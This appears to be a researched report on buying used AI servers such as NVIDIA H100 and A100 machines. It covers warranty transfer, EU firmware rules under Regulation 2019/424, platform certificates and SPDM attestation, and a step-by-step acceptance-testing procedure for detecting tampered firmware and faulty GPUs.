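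Even the first owner could not count on this support after a break-in. The GPU Expert Support terms include security patches but exclude any service made necessary by unauthorised access. A customer who found altered firmware could install NVIDIA's patches, but might have to pay someone else to investigate and clean the machine.

A second owner may be able to buy new support. Under NVIDIA's terms, an existing customer who lets support lapse and later wants it back must pay for the gap at current rates, the new period, and any reinstatement fee, and NVIDIA does not promise that support will be available. The terms don't set a price for someone who bought the hardware used. If NVIDIA applied the same formula, the buyer of a server whose support lapsed two years ago would also have to pay for those two years. A buyer should therefore send NVIDIA the serial numbers and get a written quote before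 agreeing on a price.

NVIDIA's US warranty for the DGX Spark, a small AI computer, covers only the original owner and expressly excludes anyone who acquires the product used. It lasts three months on refurbished units and a year on new ones. These terms are a poor guide to those for H100 servers, because the Spark is not a data-centre product. Using it in a large data centre or a commercial GPU cluster voids the warranty.

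### Where the firmware comes from

Many eight-GPU servers with NVIDIA GPUs are made by other companies, such as Supermicro or Dell. If NVIDIA's support staff trace a fault to a GPU in one of these servers, the customer has to request the replacement from the server's maker. The maker's rules on transfer to a second owner therefore matter at least as much as NVIDIA's.

Warranty and firmware rules vary by manufacturer. Dell has let owners transfer the rest of a hardware warranty if they register the change of ownership with the company. HP, whose server business is now HPE, announced in 2014 that owners of its ProLiant servers would need a current warranty or support contract to download the start-up firmware. It left the firmware for its iLO controllers free. Manufacturers can change their policies, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer about the specific serial number.

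Access to firmware varies in the same way. Supermicro publishes BMC firmware on its website, so Eclypsium could confirm in the Cloudborne test that its rented server had the latest version. NVIDIA distributes firmware for its own DGX servers through its support portal but publishes the update guides openly, so a second owner can see that a server's firmware is out of date and still be unable to get the newer version. If the GPU tray is in another company's server, the owner would normally ask that company first, because it tests and distributes firmware for the whole machine.

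A small cloud that already owns some supported NVIDIA equipment may have access to the portal, since buying any entitlement grants it. But NVIDIA also uses entitlements to check which products qualify for updates, and records serial numbers where they apply. A login does not necessarily give the cloud the right to install a file on a different, unsupported server.

An owner who cannot get firmware officially may take a copy from a forum or another customer. The server's signature check should reject an altered file, but Binarly showed that crafted files could pass that check on Supermicro boards. Installing an unofficial copy therefore adds a risk that the owner was trying to remove. If the maker publishes a checksum for the file, the owner should check the file against it before installing.

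### Why makers limit transfers

NVIDIA doesn't explain the limits in its GPU Expert Support terms, but other clauses suggest some reasons. NVIDIA need not support modifications by customers or others if it cannot reproduce a problem without them. The Spark warranty likewise excludes damage from repairs or alterations by anyone other than NVIDIA and its authorised representatives. Diagnosing a server rebuilt by an independent workshop could cost much more than diagnosing one assembled by its maker.

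Export controls may be another reason. NVIDIA's customers must confirm that they will not pass its products to prohibited countries or users, and a freely transferable contract would make it harder for NVIDIA to know whom it was helping.

Manufacturers also have a commercial reason. *Advances towards circular economy policies in the EU* (Talens Peiró, Polverini and colleagues, 2020) examines how the EU made its rules for servers. Three of the four researchers worked for the European Commission. They observe that repair and reuse businesses want products to last as long as possible, while some manufacturers would rather sell more new ones. Some manufacturers also complain that they alone bear the cost of designing products for easier recycling, while recyclers get most of the benefit.

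A reseller can fairly object that many of these limits treat all used machines alike. A manufacturer worried about unknown repairs has good reason to inspect a server before accepting it for support, or to charge more, but little reason to withhold a security update that it has already written for other customers and can share at little expense. Attackers can also use an unpatched server to attack other people's machines. The manufacturer has a stronger case for restricting replacement hardware, since it has to supply a GPU for each replacement.

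### What EU law requires

In the EU, the manufacturer's duty to provide firmware doesn't depend on a support contract. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/424* (2019) sets rules for servers that companies sell or put into service there, partly to make them easier to refurbish and reuse. It requires manufacturers to do the following:

- They must provide the latest security update to the firmware free of charge, from the day a model goes on sale until at least eight years after they sell the last unit.
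- They must provide the latest version of the firmware from two years after the model's launch until the same end date. They may charge for it, but the price must be fair, transparent and the same for comparable customers.
- They must provide a way to erase all the server's data storage devices securely.

If a manufacturer sold the last unit of a particular H100 server model in December 2025, it would have to offer free security updates until at least December 2033. Someone who bought one used in January 2027 would have almost seven years of updates left.

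The firmware duty began on 1 March 2021, but according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions to Commission Regulation (EU) No 2019/424*, manufacturers did not have to provide ordinary firmware, as opposed to security updates, until 1 March 2023.

The regulation's definition of firmware includes the programming of components supplied with the server, so the duty should extend to GPUs and network cards that the manufacturer installed, but perhaps not to a card that a refurbisher added later. It doesn't cover a GPU sold on its own, because the regulation applies to servers and storage products.

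Manufacturers must not fasten or seal drives, memory, processors, motherboards or graphics cards in a way that prevents their removal for repair or reuse. They must also give brokers, repairers and maintenance companies free instructions for taking the server apart, but can ask these businesses to register first.

None of this requires anyone to restore a server's firmware before reselling it. The erasure rule concerns data storage devices, and the European Commission's 2021 amendment names the previous edition of NIST's sanitization guidelines as the reference method, which does not cover restoring firmware. The regulation therefore helps the buyer obtain a genuine copy of the firmware but leaves the buyer or refurbisher to install it.

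### Whether the rules cover an eight-GPU server

The regulation exempts servers with more than four processor sockets. It defines a processor as the server's CPU and puts GPUs in a separate category, "auxiliary processing accelerators". A typical AI server has two CPUs, so the exemption doesn't apply to it, even if it has eight GPUs.

Other parts of the regulation support this reading. Its definition of a high-performance computing server mentions deep learning. It exempts these servers, and servers with built-in accelerators, from limits on idle power and energy efficiency, which would be unnecessary if the regulation didn't cover them. The Commission also says in its answers that the rules on firmware, erasure and disassembly are the same for every server the regulation covers. These answers are not legally binding, because only the European Court of Justice can settle what the regulation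 means.

Some AI hardware may still fall outside it. One exemption covers "large servers", meaning highly reliable systems delivered as complete, tested racks with at least 32 input and output slots. A manufacturer might argue that this describes an AI system built and sold as a whole rack. Another exemption covers network products with more than 11 ports. The A100 servers that Core 4 Solutions listed hardly count as network products, since they are computers for training models, although the nine network cards in each could bring them close to that number of ports.

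The age of the model may matter more. The European standards body ETSI drafted a standard for checking whether manufacturers comply with the firmware rules, *Environmental Engineering (EE); Assessment of material efficiency of ICT network infrastructure goods* (2024). The draft applies the duty to products first sold after 1 March 2021. NVIDIA's A100 dates from 2020, so the draft would exclude some A100 servers but no H100 servers. The regulation itself does not explicitly exclude older models that were still on sale after that date, so the owner of an A100 server could dispute ETSI's reading.

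### How strong the right to firmware is

The manufacturer only has to provide the latest existing version of the firmware. ETSI's draft lets the manufacturer decide which version that is, and the regulation does not expressly require it to write a fix for every new flaw. A manufacturer could apparently stop developing firmware for an old server, keep the last version online and still comply.

The regulation also doesn't specify who may claim the firmware. ETSI defines a customer as a person or organisation that has bought the product for its own internal use. The definition doesn't require the customer to have bought it from the manufacturer, so a lab that buys a used server and trains its own models on it should qualify. A refurbisher that buys servers for resale probably would not. A small cloud provider is harder to classify because it operates the servers itself but rents them to others.

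The draft also divides updates by the skill needed to install them. Manufacturers can reserve an update for themselves or their authorised partners if it poses a physical danger, could seriously damage the product, or is complex enough to require special tools or support. ETSI does not allow them to reserve updates for commercial reasons. Updating the many components of an eight-GPU server is complex, but NVIDIA's public guide gives administrators the steps, so it would be hard to argue that only a partner could do the work.

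Enforcement has been another weakness. When the Commission amended the regulation in 2021, it listed test methods for properties such as power consumption, but its entry for firmware availability read "Not available". ETSI wrote its standard to fill this gap.

NVIDIA's support terms may be compatible with the regulation, since a company can restrict its support portal and give owners security updates some other way. But if a manufacturer required the EU owner of an H100 server to buy a support contract to get a security update, the owner would have good grounds to object. It could cite the regulation in a written request and, if that failed, complain to the national authority that checks products on the market. A buyer in the United States has no such right, though it would benefit if the manufacturer published the update for everyone.

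### A replacement for the EU rules

The Commission had until March 2022 to review the regulation, and circulated a draft replacement in early 2025. *Exploring the Future of Circular Economy Eco-design Requirements* (2025), by the compliance software company Compliance & Risks, summarises the draft. It drops the exemption for large servers, which would remove most of the doubt about complete racks. Manufacturers would have to supply certain spare parts to professional repairers for at least five years after they stop selling a model, and deliver them within 10 working days during the first three years.

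The draft also addresses "parts pairing", in which a replacement part works fully only after the manufacturer approves it. Manufacturers would have to give repairers the firmware and software needed to make such a part work, but could still require them to notify the manufacturer and obtain authorisation. This would give the manufacturer a record of the replacement that no reseller could edit, which could help later buyers, but only if the manufacturer let them see it.

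The draft's future is uncertain. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Ecodesign and Energy Labelling Working Plan 2022-2024* (2025) put the revision at the stage of preparatory work in April 2025. The Commission can adopt it under the old ecodesign law only until the end of 2026, and it warned that some measures on its list might miss that date. The European Commission's *Servers and Data Storage Products* page describes the 2019 regulation as under review. If the revision misses the deadline, it would presumably fall under the newer Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) described work under that law as "still in a very early phase". Buyers should plan around the 2019 rules until a replacement takes effect.

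### What to ask of a refurbisher

A purchase contract can make up for some of what the buyer loses at transfer. It cannot make a seller's statements true, but it can make the seller pay if they turn out to be false. A buyer has the most influence before paying, and could reasonably ask for the following terms:

- **Serial numbers.** The contract should list the serial number of the chassis, motherboard, each GPU, each network card and each power supply. If a different part arrives, the buyer can then reject it without having to prove that it is worse.
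- **Ownership history.** The seller should name the previous owners or, if confidentiality prevents this, describe how they used the server. The buyer particularly needs to know whether outside customers rented it and whether anyone found a break-in. A seller who does not know should say so in writing.
- **Replaced parts.** The record should give each part's origin, the date of the replacement and the workshop that did it. It should also cover any firmware the refurbisher rewrote, with the versions and the method. Some refurbishers may be able to supply signed component records.
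- **Return rights.** The buyer should have enough time to test every machine under full load, and the contract should state which tests count and who pays for shipping.
- **A warranty from the refurbisher.** Core 4 Solutions offered a one-year replacement warranty on its A100 cluster, so this is a realistic request.

The contract should define a defect carefully, because many warranties are written for broken parts, and a GPU that returns wrong numbers may otherwise seem to work normally. Standard diagnostics missed most of the faulty GPUs at ByteDance, so a refurbisher that accepts a return only when a GPU fails those diagnostics could turn away most buyers with this problem. The contract should also allow a return if the buyer has recorded a wrong result and traced it to a particular GPU, for instance by running the same calculation on a healthy one. It should not require the buyer to reproduce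 the fault on demand, because such errors come and go.

Such faults also affect how long the cover should last. Another ByteDance GPU passed every offline test after a restart and corrupted data again a month later, so a two-week return period would have been too short. A one-year warranty would cover that case, but not a fault that first appears in the second year.

A replacement GPU may also be used, so it can carry the same risks as the original. NVIDIA reserves the right to use refurbished parts in repairs under the Spark warranty, and a used-equipment dealer will often have only refurbished parts. The buyer should ask for the same records and testing rights for each replacement GPU as for the original.

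Even a generous warranty will rarely pay for a spoiled training run. NVIDIA's Spark warranty excludes lost data and profits and caps total liability at the product's price, and a refurbisher is likely to want similar limits. If one bad GPU ruins a week's work on a 240-GPU cluster, the owner may get a new GPU but no compensation for the week. The warranty is also worth little if the refurbisher goes out of business or has no spare GPUs. A buyer of 30 servers might keep a few spare GPUs or hold back part of the price until the servers pass acceptance tests.

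Before the sale, while its support is still active, the first owner can sometimes install the latest firmware, ask the manufacturer to replace faulty GPUs, and save the service records for the next owner. This takes little effort when the buyer deals with the first owner directly. If the server has passed through a disposal firm, the support may have ended, and the buyer should negotiate the price on that basis.

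## What signed hardware and firmware records can prove

A contract can hold a seller to a list of serial numbers, but the seller wrote the list and may have made mistakes. Some manufacturers supply records that a reseller cannot edit without invalidating a digital signature. A platform certificate lists the parts that the manufacturer installed in one machine. Attestation is a signed report from a device about the firmware it currently contains. A used AI server may have either, both or neither.

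### How a platform certificate works

According to the US National Security Agency's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023), a platform certificate ties a device to one manufacturer, model and serial number and lists its internal components. The manufacturer creates the certificate while building the machine and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the list.

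A signature alone would not stop a dishonest seller from copying the certificate of a good server and presenting it with a worse one, much as the disk sellers copied serial numbers from newer drives. The server's security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), makes this harder. It holds a private key, called the endorsement key, that stays inside the chip, and the TPM's maker signs a certificate for the matching public key. The platform certificate names that TPM certificate as its "holder". In one example in Boyens and colleagues' NIST guide, HP Inc. signed the platform certificate, and the holder is a TPM from the chipmaker Infineon.

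A buyer's software then checks three things:

1. It verifies the signature on the platform certificate and traces it back to a root certificate from the manufacturer.
2. It confirms that the machine contains the TPM named in the certificate.
3. It reads the make, model and serial number of each installed part and compares them with the list.

The third step is the weakest because the software usually has to accept what each part reports about itself. A forger could therefore give a replacement memory module the original's serial number and produce a match.

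The second step also has a weakness. NSA notes that a server's TPM is typically an add-on that the customer orders separately. If it plugs into the motherboard, somebody could move it to another machine along with the certificate. The chassis and motherboard serial numbers should then fail to match, unless the forger has changed those too. Dell's servers also have a second private key, protected by the BMC, and Dell's software makes the BMC prove that it has this key before comparing any parts.

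### Recording a change of parts

A platform certificate describes the server as it left the factory, so any later upgrade or repair will make the comparison fail. A reseller that changes a machine's hardware can record the changes in a supplementary Delta Platform Certificate, and NSA advises buyers to require this in the purchase contract. The guide covers equipment ordered from manufacturers and the resellers that customise it, but a refurbisher that swaps parts does the same kind of work.

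Each supplementary certificate refers back to the original, and several can form a chain. For a server with three past owners, a complete chain would be close to a full history of its parts, but a single undocumented repair would break the chain.

The supplementary certificate also has a different signer. Boyens and colleagues explain that the manufacturer issues the original, while the machine's owner generally issues the supplement. NSA assigns this task to the reseller. Either way, the buyer needs the signer's public key and a reason to believe what it signs. A valid signature from an unknown workshop proves only that the workshop made the statement, which is still of some use because the workshop cannot later deny having made it.

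NSA wants organisations to test every delivered device automatically, preferably on an isolated network. The device must have an active TPM, a platform certificate that matches its components, and Secure Boot, which makes the UEFI start only signed software. NSA says buyers should treat any device that fails as defective and return it. This rule is sensible for new servers, but a buyer of refurbished servers who applied it strictly would have to return every machine with a legitimate but unrecorded repair.

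### What NIST built and what it left out

Boyens and colleagues worked with manufacturers to show that these checks can work on real equipment. They started with laptops from Dell, HP Inc. and Lenovo, then added three servers and a set of disks:

| Equipment | How the check worked |
|---|---|
| Dell PowerEdge R650 server | Dell's factory stored the certificate in the BMC. Dell's software marks a swapped or missing part as a "Mismatch" and logs which part it expected and which it found. |
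| HPE ProLiant DL360 server | HPE's factory stored the certificate on the server, and an open-source tool from HPE checked it. The check needs no network connection. |
| Server with an Intel S2600WT board | An administrator downloaded the certificate and a detailed parts file from Intel's website, using the server's serial number. |
| Three Seagate Exos X18 disks | Each disk proved its identity with its own private key and signed a report on its firmware. |

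The disks come closest to solving the problem of parts that report false details. Seagate gives each disk a certificate containing the disk's serial number, and the disk must sign a fresh challenge to show that it holds the matching key. On a disk with this feature, this check should expose a copied serial number but not a reset usage counter.

The team tested Intel's software by giving it the parts file of a different computer, and then the wrong platform certificate. The software correctly rejected both. The team also changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine to imitate a component swap, and the monitoring software detected the change. These tests show that the comparison works when a replacement part reports its own details. The team did not test a part that reported the old part's details, and Boyens and colleagues say that their evaluation was not a "red-team exercise", in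 which testers play the attacker.

They also recorded what happens after a legitimate repair. On some laptops, they issued supplementary certificates themselves. For Intel's system, an administrator uploaded the new configuration and Intel's service produced new records. For a Dell server, Dell's technicians had to create the new parts list, which Dell then signed. An independent refurbisher could not have done that alone, so a Dell server with replaced memory might reach its next owner with a permanent mismatch between its parts and its signed list.

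The demonstration included no GPUs or AI servers. Boyens and colleagues also excluded changes to the operating system, and some of their software was experimental. They used a commercial product from Eclypsium to scan for unexpected or outdated firmware. But they postponed using a standard in which the manufacturer signs a list of correct firmware values, because it depended on manufacturers' support. They also postponed wider use of SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard that lets individual components prove their identity and report their firmware. NVIDIA has since documented such reports for some of its equipment.

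### How a component reports its firmware

NVIDIA gives an unusually complete account for the switch tray of its GB200 NVL system, a rack-sized AI computer newer than the H100. The tray holds the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, the following components report:

| Component | What the signed report covers |
|---|---|
| BMC | Its firmware |
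| FPGA, a chip whose circuits depend on a file loaded into it | That file |
| UEFI on the tray's main processor | The UEFI firmware |
| Two NVSwitch chips | The firmware of each |
| TPM | The programs that start the operating system, and some UEFI settings |

For all but the TPM, a separate chip called an external root of trust does the measuring and signing. The BMC therefore does not have to report on itself, whereas it did in the iLOBleed attacks.

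A check of the BMC's firmware goes like this:

1. The buyer's computer, called the verifier, generates a random number and sends it to the tray with a request for a report. Because the number is new each time, an old report will not satisfy the request.
2. The root of trust calculates a 384-bit digest of the firmware. It covers both flash chips that hold copies of the BMC's firmware, and it also measures its own firmware.
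3. The root of trust signs these measurements together with the random number, using a private key that only it can access.
4. The verifier fetches the certificate for that key. It follows the chain of signatures on the certificate up to NVIDIA's certificate authority, which shows that NVIDIA issued the key.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes and signs for each firmware release.

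In simplified notation, the root of trust returns the measurements *m* and the signature

*s* = Sign(*k*, *n*, *m*)

where *k* is its private key and *n* is the random number. The verifier accepts the report if *s* is valid for the certified public key, *n* is the number it sent, and every measurement that has a reference value equals that value. The single bit that Eclypsium changed in the Cloudborne test would have produced a completely different digest.

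The BMC still collects the reports and passes them on, so a compromised BMC could withhold a report, but it could not sign a false one without the root of trust's key. In NVIDIA's command-line tool, the random number is optional, and the BMC generates one if the administrator leaves it out. Altered firmware could then reuse a number from an earlier session and replay a report from when the BMC was clean. A buyer should always supply the number and check the report on a different computer.

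NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* says that the reference values leave out serial numbers and anything else that differs between units, and that the verifier should ignore any measurement without a reference value. A match therefore shows that a genuine NVIDIA component contains a particular NVIDIA firmware release, but the platform certificate is needed to show that the component belongs in this machine. The comparison might also miss code hidden in a BMC's saved settings, like the code Moore demonstrated, because NVIDIA lists the BMC's firmware image as what it measures.

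A mismatch can have a mundane cause. NVIDIA ships BMC and FPGA firmware in one package with one set of reference values, so an administrator who updates only the BMC may create a combination that matches neither the old set nor the new one. The verifier can also cause a mismatch by comparing an NVSwitch report with the reference values for UEFI.

### What an H100 server can report

An H100 server may not offer the same reports as a GB200 switch tray. NVIDIA first developed attestation for confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, according to the programme of CC Summit (2026). Confidential computing protects a customer's data and model from whoever operates the server by running the work in a confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the rest of the system.

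The owner of a used H100 has to set up that environment before checking the GPU. NVIDIA's *Attestation* requires a confidential virtual machine, a GPU model that supports the feature and a suitable driver. For a server with eight GPUs, NVIDIA has a related mode called Protected PCIe. In the sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the software finds eight GPUs and four NVSwitches and generates one random number for the GPUs and another for the switches. It then verifies both sets of reports and checks that the devices are connected as expected. If every check passes, the owner has good evidence that all 12 chips are genuine and contain approved firmware.

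The GPU's report covers its start-up firmware, the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and its fuses, which are one-time switches that fix settings permanently. It does not cover the driver, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. This matters little to a buyer who installs a fresh operating system. The report also doesn't cover the server's BMC or UEFI.

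Newer GPUs are easier to check. In May 2026 NVIDIA launched Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service (Converge Digest, 2026). A small program on each server collects a signed report from every GPU, and NVIDIA compares it with the reference values daily or on demand. This works without confidential computing, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. NVIDIA's *DEB Installation* states that H100-generation GPUs can use the service "without attestation". A used H100 can therefore show as healthy in Fleet Intelligence even though nobody has verified its firmware.

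Buyers of the 9,600 A100s on eBay should not expect to verify them through attestation. A 2024 reply in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC* describes SPDM on the A100's generation as a proof of concept and says attestation was "effectively just Hopper", the H100's generation.

The boards around the GPUs are harder to assess. *Version 1.0.0*, NVIDIA's first firmware list for the DGX H100, includes separate root-of-trust chips for the server's BMC, its UEFI and the GPU tray. NVIDIA's 2026 list still includes the GPU tray's chip. According to a reply in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, the external chip controls the flash memory and authenticates the firmware before the H100 starts. The reply adds that the chip can also send signed reports on itself and the flash contents without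 going through the main processor.

So the H100 boards appear to have the necessary hardware, but a forum reply is weak evidence that an owner can get these reports. A report is also of little use without reference values for the same board, so a buyer should ask the server's maker for both. The answer may differ between NVIDIA's own DGX machines and an H100 server from Supermicro or Dell, because those companies design their own motherboards and choose their own BMCs.

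The network cards have clearer documentation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the attestation reports from the ConnectX-7, the card that links a DGX H100 to its cluster. The reports are available from firmware version 28.38, but the first DGX H100 release came with version 28.36. If the cards in an early machine were never updated, the buyer has to install newer firmware to get a report, and the update will normally overwrite the firmware the buyer wanted to inspect. In releases after April 2025, the report also identifies the card's model. NVIDIA plans to add a field showing whether special debugging permissions have been active since the last restart.

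### One network card and four memory modules

Suppose a refurbisher sells an H100 server that came with a platform certificate. The certificate lists 32 memory modules and nine network cards, among other parts. The refurbisher has replaced four of the modules and one of the cards but has not issued a supplementary certificate. The case is invented, and the buyer's software would report something like this:

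| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's signature | Valid |
| TPM | The one named in the certificate |
| Chassis and motherboard | Match |
| Memory modules | 28 match, 4 do not |
| Network cards | 8 match, 1 does not |
| Overall | Fail |

A detailed log would also list the five expected serial numbers and the five found. The buyer would then know that this is the right server and which parts have changed, but not why they changed.

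The five mismatches show that someone changed the server, but the log would look the same under three different explanations. The refurbisher may have replaced broken parts with good ones. Someone may have kept four good modules and fitted cheap ones in their place. Or an attacker may have installed a network card with altered firmware and changed the memory to make the card look like part of a routine repair. If a buyer believed beforehand that honest repairs were 500 times as common as hostile swaps, the mismatches give no reason to change that ratio, because each explanation predicts them equally well.

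The buyer needs other evidence to tell the explanations apart. If the new network card is a ConnectX-7 with recent enough firmware, it can produce a signed report. A valid report would show that NVIDIA made the card and that its firmware is an approved release, which would make the hostile explanation much less likely. Ordinary memory modules have no signing key, so the buyer would have to inspect and test them. The refurbisher's invoices and repair notes may explain all five parts.

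With a supplementary certificate from the refurbisher, the same server would have passed. A dishonest refurbisher could also have signed one, so the pass would be only as reliable as the refurbisher. But the buyer would have known from the start which business was responsible for each new part, and any sixth mismatch would have stood out, whereas it could easily go unnoticed among five unexplained ones.

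The check can also miss tampering altogether. If the attacker had rewritten the firmware on one of the original network cards, all nine cards' serial numbers would still match.

A repair to some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs has looked like tampering. Some Hopper GPUs with faulty memory can be kept in service by permanently switching off the bad memory channel, which means programming fuses on the chip. Attestation also measures these fuses, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognise the change as legitimate. NVIDIA warned customers that repaired GPUs might fail attestation without any security breach, and told them to update the driver.

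A second owner would want to know about that repair, but a repaired GPU passes with the newer driver, so a pass does not tell the buyer whether the GPU has had a memory fault. A buyer who sees a failure should update the driver and repeat the check before accusing anybody.

After accepting the server, the buyer can make their own signed parts list, which Boyens and colleagues suggest as a baseline for later checks. Those checks would reveal a part swapped later, but any problem already in the machine becomes part of the baseline.

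### What a valid signature leaves open

Many used servers will have no platform certificate to check. NSA says some manufacturers include certificates as standard and others sell them as an option, so the first owner may never have ordered one. The second owner cannot get a true factory record later unless the manufacturer kept the data. The certificate is still worth asking for, because on some servers it stays in the machine. Dell stores it in the BMC, and HPE makes it available through its controller, iLO.

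Attestation also covers only some of the parts with firmware. NVIDIA's 2026 list of these parts for the DGX H100 includes power supplies, drives, and the retimers that clean up fast signals between boards, but a report from the GPUs doesn't cover them. In 2023, NSA expected SPDM to extend to "thousands of internal components" such as drives, memory and network cards. It advised buyers to prefer parts that support the standard, but that doesn't help with an H100 server built before such parts supported it.

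Approved firmware can still be unsafe, because an old release with a known flaw matches its own reference values. The buyer should decide which version to expect before comparing the server's report with the reference values for that version. Trying every published set until one matches would prove only that the firmware was once official.

All of these checks depend on the manufacturer. NVIDIA says that, for its network products, it both vouches for the devices and supplies the reference values. It also runs online services that verify GPU reports, distribute reference values and check whether certificates are still valid. A local mode for H100 servers does the comparison on the owner's machine, though the sample command still includes a key for NVIDIA's services. If NVIDIA stopped maintaining these services for old GPUs, a second owner could find it much harder to check even an unchanged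 machine. A stolen signing key would be worse, because whoever had it could produce false reports that passed the checks.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes measurements that do not rely on the manufacturer's keys. A customer can make them on a rented GPU without special access, to check its identity, its class and roughly where it is. In a test with a B200, a Blackwell GPU, measurements from 169 points on the internet placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The owner of a used server can already see where it is, but checking the GPU's class without NVIDIA's help could be useful, although this does not check the firmware.

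These signatures don't measure wear. One of ByteDance's faulty GPUs could have a defective multiplication circuit and still have genuine firmware, a valid certificate and a correct attestation report. A platform certificate lists parts, not hours of use, and neither kind of record identifies the people who rented the server or had its administrator password. The buyer has to get that history from earlier owners, and can find defective circuits only by running calculations on the machine.

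## How a buyer can test a used server before it joins a cluster

A buyer can build an acceptance test for used servers largely from existing checks. The NSA gives advice on testing new computers at delivery, Eclypsium gives advice on testing rented servers, and several AI companies describe how they test machines that are new or back from repair. None of this guidance was written for resold AI servers, so the buyer has to infer some steps from the evidence on leftover firmware, false histories and faulty GPUs.

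The buyer runs the quick checks first, to avoid spending days testing a server with the wrong GPUs. They collect attestations before restoring the firmware, because rewriting a chip destroys the evidence of what it contained. They set new passwords after restoring the firmware, because an altered BMC could record them.

| Step | Catches | Can miss | Reject the server if | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
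| 1. Isolate the machine | Malware that contacts its author | Malware that stays quiet | It tries to reach an address that nobody can explain | Published for new computers |
| 2. Match serial numbers and parts to the sale record | Wrong, missing or swapped parts | Parts with copied serial numbers | A part differs and the seller cannot document the change | Published for new computers |
| 3. Collect attestations | Altered firmware on parts that can report it | Parts that cannot report, and old versions with known flaws | A signature is invalid, or a mismatch remains after a driver update | Published by NVIDIA for its own parts; the timing is inferred |
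| 4. Restore the firmware by a trusted route | Alterations to the BMC and UEFI | Altered firmware on other parts | The old firmware contains unexplained code, or the new copy fails comparison | Reflashing is published for rented servers; writing the chips from outside is inferred |
| 5. Replace credentials and keys | Forgotten accounts and old passwords | Hidden code that needs no password | A deleted account or key comes back | Mostly published; clearing the TPM is inferred |
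| 6. Stress the hardware | Overheating, slow GPUs and bad connections | Rare wrong results | It fails again after someone has checked the cables and cooling | Published by AI companies |
| 7. Compare a small training run with known outputs | Wrong results in the calculations tested | Faults that only other models trigger | Its results differ and software does not explain why | Published for a cloud's own machines |
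| 8. Admit it on probation | Faults that take days or weeks to appear | Malware that waits for valuable data | It corrupts data, or keeps failing health checks | Inferred, with published rules for repeat failures |

### Inspecting the server as it arrived

The buyer should set up the isolated network that NSA suggests and also give each BMC its own connection, with no route to the internet or to other BMCs. Otherwise one altered BMC could attack a server that has already passed its tests. A separate computer can record what each machine tries to contact. Some of these attempts will be harmless, such as a server trying to reach its first owner's time server.

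The buyer then reads the serial numbers from the labels, the BMC and a freshly installed operating system, and compares them with the contract. If the server has a platform certificate, HIRS, an open-source NSA tool, can check its signature and list of parts. An ordinary listing of attached devices can also reveal a dead GPU. The health checks in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, flag a GPU as faulty if its revision number in that listing is "ff" or "00".

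A buyer can also read the GPUs' memory-repair records at the same time. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang et al., 2024) examined A100 servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud whose GPUs had replaced failing rows of memory. Among servers with one to ten of these memory errors, 5.6% ran real workloads too slowly, compared with 83.3% of those with more than ten. Only 0.18% of all servers had more than ten, so the 83.3% figure may rest on few machines, but a buyer who finds a GPU with that many errors has good reason to ask for another.

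The buyer should next collect attestation reports, which H100 GPUs and recent ConnectX-7 cards can usually supply. A100s cannot supply them, so a missing report is no reason to return one. The buyer should also save the BMC's logs and a copy of its firmware before changing anything. Old logs may show past faults or the name of an earlier owner's network, which the seller may not know.

### Restoring the firmware and replacing keys

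Eclypsium advises customers who rent servers to check the firmware for implants, consider reflashing it, and watch for changes while the server is in use. It advises cloud providers to update the UEFI through the BMC. On a used server, a compromised BMC could interfere with that update, so it is safer to rewrite both the UEFI and BMC flash chips with an external programmer. Rewriting the chips this way takes skilled work on every machine, so a buyer without valuable secrets might do it only for suspicious servers and use ordinary updates for the rest.

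If the saved firmware contains code that the manufacturer cannot explain, the buyer should keep the copy as evidence and stop accepting servers from that shipment until someone has examined them. The same intruder may have had access to other machines from the same owner.

The buyer then deletes every old BMC account, gives each server a different password, restores the manufacturer's Secure Boot keys, and clears the TPM. Clearing the TPM removes keys that earlier owners created but leaves the factory key that a platform certificate depends on. NSA recommends locking down the UEFI after acceptance, which means setting its passwords, fixing the boot order, and confirming that Secure Boot is on. Afterwards the buyer should disconnect the power, restart the server, and check the accounts again. If a deleted account has returned on an isolated server, something inside the server restored it.

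### Stressing the hardware

Large operators keep this step short. The AI company Reflection puts every new or repaired server through 2 to 2.5 hours of load on its GPUs, main processors and connections, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Amazon's tests, described in *GUARD*, take 1 to 2 hours. Amazon measures how fast each GPU calculates under sustained load and how fast each pair of GPUs exchanges data, then links two servers and times them working together. It tried groups of two, four and eight servers and found two enough to expose most network problems.

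Measuring speed is important because a server with a broken part can still finish a test correctly. When a network card fails, the communication software silently sends that GPU's traffic through another card. Fixing one such case at Amazon shortened each training step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds. Heat also slows GPUs. In one set of Amazon's measurements, a GPU at 50°C ran at 1.93 gigahertz and one at 77°C ran at 1.38.

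The choice of tests also matters. Xiong and colleagues tested more than 3,000 A100 servers while Microsoft was building new clusters, and 10.36% failed at least one test. In a test of the network cards, 6.04% of the servers failed, while only 0.23% failed plain matrix multiplication on the GPUs. They also found A100s that performed normally when calculating or communicating but slowed down when doing both at once, so a buyer should include a test that combines the two. Microsoft has published its tests as open-source software.

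These servers had just arrived in Microsoft's clusters, and at the rate they failed, between six and seven of every 64 machines would fail. Several failures among 64 used machines therefore wouldn't show that used servers are unusually bad. Some problems will also have simple causes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that engineers found badly seated cables and servers listed in the wrong order during the first weeks of the clusters that trained the open language model OLMo 2.

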